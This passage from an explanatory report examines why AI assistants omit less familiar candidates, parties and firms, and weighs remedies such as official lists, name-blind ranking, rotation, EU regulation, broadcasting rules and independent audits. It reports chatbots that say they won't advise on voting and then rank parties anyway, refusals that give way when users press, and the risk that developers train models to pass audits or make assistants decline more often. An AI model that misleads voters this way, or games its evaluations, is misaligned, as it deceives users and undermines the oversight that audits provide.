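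A better study would cover several model releases and begin with a change in sales that assistants didn't cause. For example, a supermarket chain might start stocking a small coffee brand in some countries but not others. If the loop exists, assistants should recommend the brand more often in the countries where its sales rose, first when they search the web and later without searching. Its sales should then rise again, and by more among people who use assistants than among similar people who don't.

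## What developers, regulators and information providers can do

The right remedy depends on why an assistant leaves out a name. An official candidate list helps if the assistant lacks the names of those running, but not if it has every name and still leaves out the less familiar ones. Researchers have tested few remedies in working assistants, though experiments on the causes suggest which ones are likely to help.

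| Why a name loses out | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't recall it, or it is newer than the training cutoff | Look up an official list | Someone has to keep the list complete and current |
| The model knows little about what it offers | Retrieve similar amounts of text about every option | Parties and firms describe themselves favourably |
| The model prefers familiar names among similar options | Hide names while ranking, and rotate close options | The ranking ignores deserved reputations |
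| The request is too vague to bring up a specialist | Ask about the user's needs first | The user has to answer more questions |
| Crawlers can't reach the pages that describe it | Open selected pages to search crawlers | Publishers may lose visitors |

### Official lists and party documents

Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI and Google added official election data to their assistants. The nonprofit Democracy Works collects the data with state and local election officials (*Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026). *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's information as covering registration, deadlines and voting locations, and *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes Google's similarly. Neither post mentions candidate lists, although assistants seem to have more trouble with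 those than with voting rules.

There is weak evidence that official data reduces errors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, describes an October test of seven chatbots. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. ChatGPT puts the Democracy Works data into its answers, while Claude shows a banner linking to the nonprofit's website. But the two assistants differ in many other ways, some of the answers may predate ChatGPT's new data, and both companies disputed parts of the findings.

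Web search alone doesn't guarantee that an assistant will list every candidate. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web in response to 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. These figures measure how often the models searched, not whether they named every candidate. A developer could prevent omissions by having ordinary software insert the official candidate list into the answer. The list would then be as complete as the election office's data. For a race with 61 candidates, a link or a menu would be enough.

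Voters can't learn what candidates stand for from a list of who is running. *AI ValgChat FV26*, a chatbot for Danish elections, takes simple facts, such as a party's leader and founding year, from a fixed table. For policy questions, it searches party programmes, text from party websites and Wikipedia pages, which are kept in a separate collection for each party. If a user wants advice, it records the user's priorities, asks follow-up questions over several turns, and then has a language model suggest parties.

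Keeping each party's documents in a separate collection stops a party with many pages from crowding out the others. Suppose a shared collection holds 1,000 documents, including 400 about an old party and 10 about a new one. Ten documents drawn at random would include, on average, four about the old party and 0.1 about the new one. With separate collections, the software can fetch the same number for each party.

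This should help with parties that models have little information about, but it may not remove a bias toward familiar or hard-line ones. ValgChat's recommendations still come from a language model rather than a fixed scoring formula, and its developers give no test results. They could test it on the voter profiles from the University of Copenhagen's study to see whether it recommends Venstre, which some models never ranked first, to the voters who best match the party.

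### Ranking without names

A developer can remove brand names, have the model rank the product descriptions, and then put the names back. The names then can't affect the ranking unless a description reveals the name. Telling a model to be fair probably isn't enough. When Chen and Koudas told models that brand names carried no information, the names still changed which products reached the top three.

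Hiding firms' names also hides the reputations that some of them have earned. The developer could replace each name with facts that help show whether the firm is trustworthy, such as its years in business, complaints to a regulator and number of reviews. An established firm would still benefit from a long record, but not from fame alone.

If several options are about equally good, the assistant could rotate which ones it names. Suppose ten insurers have quality scores of 90, 89, 89, 88, 88, 87, 80, 78, 75 and 70, and the assistant names three in each answer.

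| How the assistant chooses three | Insurers that ever appear | How often each of them appears | Average score of those named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top three | 3 | 100% | 89.3 |
| At random from the six within three points of the best | 6 | 50% | 88.5 |
| At random from all ten | 10 | 30% | 83.4 |

Rotating the best six doubles the number of insurers that customers hear about and lowers the average score by only 0.8 points. Rotating all ten lowers it by 5.9. These scores are invented, and nobody seems to have measured this trade-off in assistants' real recommendations. Rotation also depends on fair scores. If a new insurer scores 80 only because it has few reviews, rotating the top six won't help it.

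Ordinary software should make the random choice, because models are bad at it, as Jang and colleagues found.

Tie-breaking rules can matter a great deal even without a language model. Smartvote, Switzerland's main voting advice application, breaks ties by last name. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) estimates that someone who exploited this rule could increase a favoured contender's visibility by up to 210%. Drawing lots instead would remove this advantage and take little effort, though the software would have to store each draw so that users could reproduce their results.

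Assistants that ask what the user needs should also help smaller firms, since the tilt towards popular brands weakened when Monaco and colleagues described the buyer. The effect was modest, so one question about budget won't bring up every specialist firm. An assistant could also state how many options it considered, for example "three of the 14 insurers that cover your bike". This would take one sentence, but we don't know whether it would lead people to look further.

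### Declining to give voting advice

The big developers don't clearly rule out recommending a candidate. OpenAI promises answers that are objective by default and bans political ads and mass campaign messaging, but its election policy has no explicit rule on voting advice. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reach their own conclusions rather than steer them. Richardson doesn't address voting advice. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that xAI has no clear election policy and that Grok readily endorses candidates.

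In 2024, Google restricted election answers in Gemini and AI Overviews because the technology could make mistakes. By June 2026, Gemini and Google's AI Mode were answering election questions again. Bernard points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for political bias now count some refusals against the model. A developer that wants to score well therefore has a reason to let its model answer.

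Refusals also tend to be unreliable. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 European and US elections and found that what the chatbots blocked was highly inconsistent between languages. Bot Mutiny reports that four of the five chatbots NPR tested before the midterms produced lists of candidates to vote for when pressed.

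An assistant can also decline to recommend a party and then steer the voter anyway. In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini often said they couldn't tell people how to vote, then ranked the parties. Simon argues that the cautious opening may make the ranking seem more trustworthy. Even an assistant that never recommends anyone can leave a party out of a neutral summary, so refusing to recommend doesn't reduce the skew in which parties it mentions.

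Simon wants assistants to refer voters to official election sites and voting advice applications unless their own advice meets high standards of accuracy and consistency. This would have spared Tisza's supporters much bad advice. But in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) notes that voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. The people who follow politics least gained most from Gemini's advice in Atkinson and Saproza's study, but they may never click a referral link. Erikson therefore opposes Brazil's ban on chatbot voting advice, introduced in March 2026, and would keep the advice available but require independent audits. Ekő's tests suggest that the ban didn't stop chatbots from giving voting advice.

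Voting advice applications can be skewed too. Berdoz and colleagues calculate that changing Smartvote's matching method could make it recommend a party up to 105% more often, and choosing questions that suit the party could make it do so up to 261% more often. Smartvote also favours candidates who answer "rather yes" instead of "yes".

Smartvote can make a moderate candidate look like a better match than a firm one because it squares the gaps between the voter's and the candidate's answers before adding them up. Suppose a voter and a candidate agree on half the questions and disagree on the other half, and the voter answers every question with either 0 ("no") or 100 ("yes"). If the candidate also answers only 0 or 100, the gaps are 0 and 100. If the candidate answers 25 or 75 instead, the gaps are 25 and 75. The gaps average 50 in both cases, but their squares average 5,000 for the firm candidate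 and 3,125 for the moderate one.

Some parties could quadruple their visibility on Smartvote by softening their candidates' answers. The researchers were able to find this flaw because Smartvote publishes its method and shared its data. ChatGPT's method for matching voters to parties, if it has a consistent one, is not public.

### Registers and newspapers

Election offices could publish each ballot in a format that software can read, with every candidate's name, party, website and statement. A business register could do the same for firms. With these records, assistants should be less likely to invent doctors or recommend closed restaurants. But a register shows only that a firm exists and is licensed, so it helps a newcomer get listed as an option but not ranked higher.

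Local contenders stand to benefit most from better information. The Dutch data protection authority repeated its chatbot test for the March 2026 municipal elections and found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to the chatbots' lack of information about local parties.

The choice is harder for news publishers. If a local newspaper admits AI crawlers, assistants can learn about the candidates it covers, but readers who get their answer from an assistant may not visit the newspaper's site. If it blocks them, assistants may rely on the candidates' own websites instead, as some did in Japan. The newspaper could compromise by admitting search crawlers only to its election guide and blocking crawlers that collect training text. This would protect most of its work, but later models would learn little from its coverage in training.

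### European rules

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover, as EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports.

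The main benefit of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) here may be that it gives researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study risks to elections and media pluralism. If the data include which candidates, parties and firms ChatGPT named to real users, researchers could measure exposure directly instead of estimating it from test questions. The law doesn't define how much attention a small party or firm is due.

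The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, so it may not cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, the law could fail to cover cases where ChatGPT leaves out a new party only because it didn't search.

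The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those intended to influence how people vote. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in 2026 delayed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after that date.

It isn't clear whether the EU will classify ChatGPT or Gemini as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat an AI tool as high-risk if it compares a voter's views with parties' positions and presents the closest match. A general chatbot is not high-risk if it clearly declines to give voting advice or provides only neutral facts. A traditional questionnaire with fixed scoring doesn't count as AI. The draft doesn't mention an assistant that declines to give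 advice and then ranks the parties.

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* interprets the draft guidelines to mean that a general chatbot without safeguards can count as a voting advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so clearly. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that with general-purpose tools the user sets the purpose and may take on the provider's duties. That makes sense for a company that builds a voting guide on top of ChatGPT, but little sense for a private voter. The act exempts personal use from the duties it places on users, so nobody would be responsible for the advice. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

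The draft could also encourage developers to make assistants decline more often, because declining keeps the assistants out of the high-risk category. Its passages on elections include no test of whether neutral information is complete, so an assistant that describes only the two largest parties could satisfy them.

### Self-preference and paid placement

Competition law addresses the narrower problem of companies promoting their own services over rivals'. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above its rivals' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The Digital Markets Act now forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from favouring their own services in rankings. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could become a gatekeeper if OpenAI meets the law's thresholds.

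These rules could matter if Google's AI Overviews cite YouTube more than its content deserves, or if a retailer's assistant recommends the retailer's own brand. They don't help a drill maker that assistants such as ChatGPT never mention, because OpenAI has no stake in DeWalt, the rival brand ChatGPT might recommend instead.

Paid placement would give an assistant's developer a financial stake in what it recommends. EU consumer law already requires search services to disclose when a firm has paid for a higher position, and the Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to publish a record of its ads. Disclosure alone may not change much. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label and a warning only slightly reduced the share of people who chose a promoted book. Keeping paid placement out of answers altogether would be safer.

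### How broadcasters divide attention

Broadcasting regulators have worked for decades on how much attention a small party should get. In the United States, if a radio or television station lets one candidate use its airtime, section 315 of the Communications Act requires it to offer the same opportunity to every other legally qualified candidate for that office, though the rule has large exceptions.

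The exceptions date from 1959, when Lar Daly, a frequent but unsuccessful candidate for office, ran for mayor of Chicago. News programmes had shown the sitting mayor, so the Federal Communications Commission decided that stations owed Daly free time. Equal shares proved unworkable in everyday reporting, and Congress exempted news programmes within months.

Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, uses a more flexible rule. During an election, broadcasters must give each party "due weight" based on its past or current support, and must also consider parties with significant views. After nominations close, a report about a constituency must list every candidate standing there.

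Ofcom's rules would work quite well for assistants. When a voter asks who is running, the assistant would name every candidate. When it describes the campaign, it would give more space to parties with more support, judged by current polls as well as past results. Tisza would have received plenty of attention in Hungary despite its short record. In Japan, Team Mirai would have had a claim to a mention for its distinctive position on the consumption tax.

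Enforcement would be harder than in broadcasting. A regulator can watch the same programme that viewers saw, but an assistant gives millions of private answers that vary from user to user, so the regulator would have to judge the assistant from a large sample of them.

### Audits before and after release

Developers could run name-swap tests for both products and parties before they release a model. They already run similar tests for ideology. Anthropic checks whether Claude treats views from across the political spectrum with equal care, and two models scored 95% and 96%. The description of that test doesn't mention party size, so a model could pass it and still ignore every small party.

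A test before release can't detect later changes to a model or to the instructions and filters around it. Metaxa and Engler argue for permanent public monitoring across many models, countries and languages, though they concede that it would be expensive. Their AI Watchman project recorded what may have been a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on topics related to Israel in August 2025.

Monitors need more answers to detect smaller changes. Suppose an assistant names a party in 50% of answers, and an update cuts this to 30%. Monitors would need about 93 answers before the update and 93 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If they asked 100 questions a week about each of 20 parties on six assistants, they would collect 624,000 answers a year. Asking about all the parties in a single question would reduce that number considerably.

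Voting advice from AI assistants needs independent auditors. Erikson suggests that governments or AI companies fund universities and civil society groups to do the audits, or that governments require companies to hire outside auditors. Few voters would read the results, but newspapers would report them, as they did with the Dutch authority's findings. Auditors would need to test the apps people use, not only the programming interfaces, and keep some questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass the audits.

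### Poor products and fringe parties

The main objection to equal exposure is that some firms and parties are obscure for good reason. An assistant that recommended every insurer equally often would send customers to bad ones, and doing the same for political parties would promote extremist and joke parties.

This is a good argument against giving every option an equal share of recommendations, but it doesn't apply to complete lists, because naming all nine candidates for governor doesn't endorse any of them. It also doesn't apply to rotation among close options, since the assistant can exclude any firm that falls clearly short. For voting advice, matching on policy already means that fringe parties are recommended only to people who share their views.

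Assistants can promote fringe parties even without a correction. In Atkinson and Saproza's study, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD more often than the distance formula did, so correcting it to match the formula would have reduced the party's exposure.

Quality thresholds may exclude a new firm only because it lacks reviews. An assistant could reserve an occasional mention for new firms that meet basic standards, and label them as new. If 2% of those mentions led to a sale and one buyer in five wrote a review, a firm would need 5,000 mentions to get 20 reviews. A popular assistant could provide that many mentions without much harm to its users, but only for a limited number of firms at a time.

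Thresholds for parties involve the same compromise. In Britain, a party generally has to contest at least a sixth of the seats to qualify for an election broadcast. This rule keeps out most publicity seekers and doesn't depend on how popular a party's views are. Tisza would have passed a similar test in Hungary because it ran nationwide. A new party that starts in a single town would fail, so assistants would need a separate threshold for local elections.
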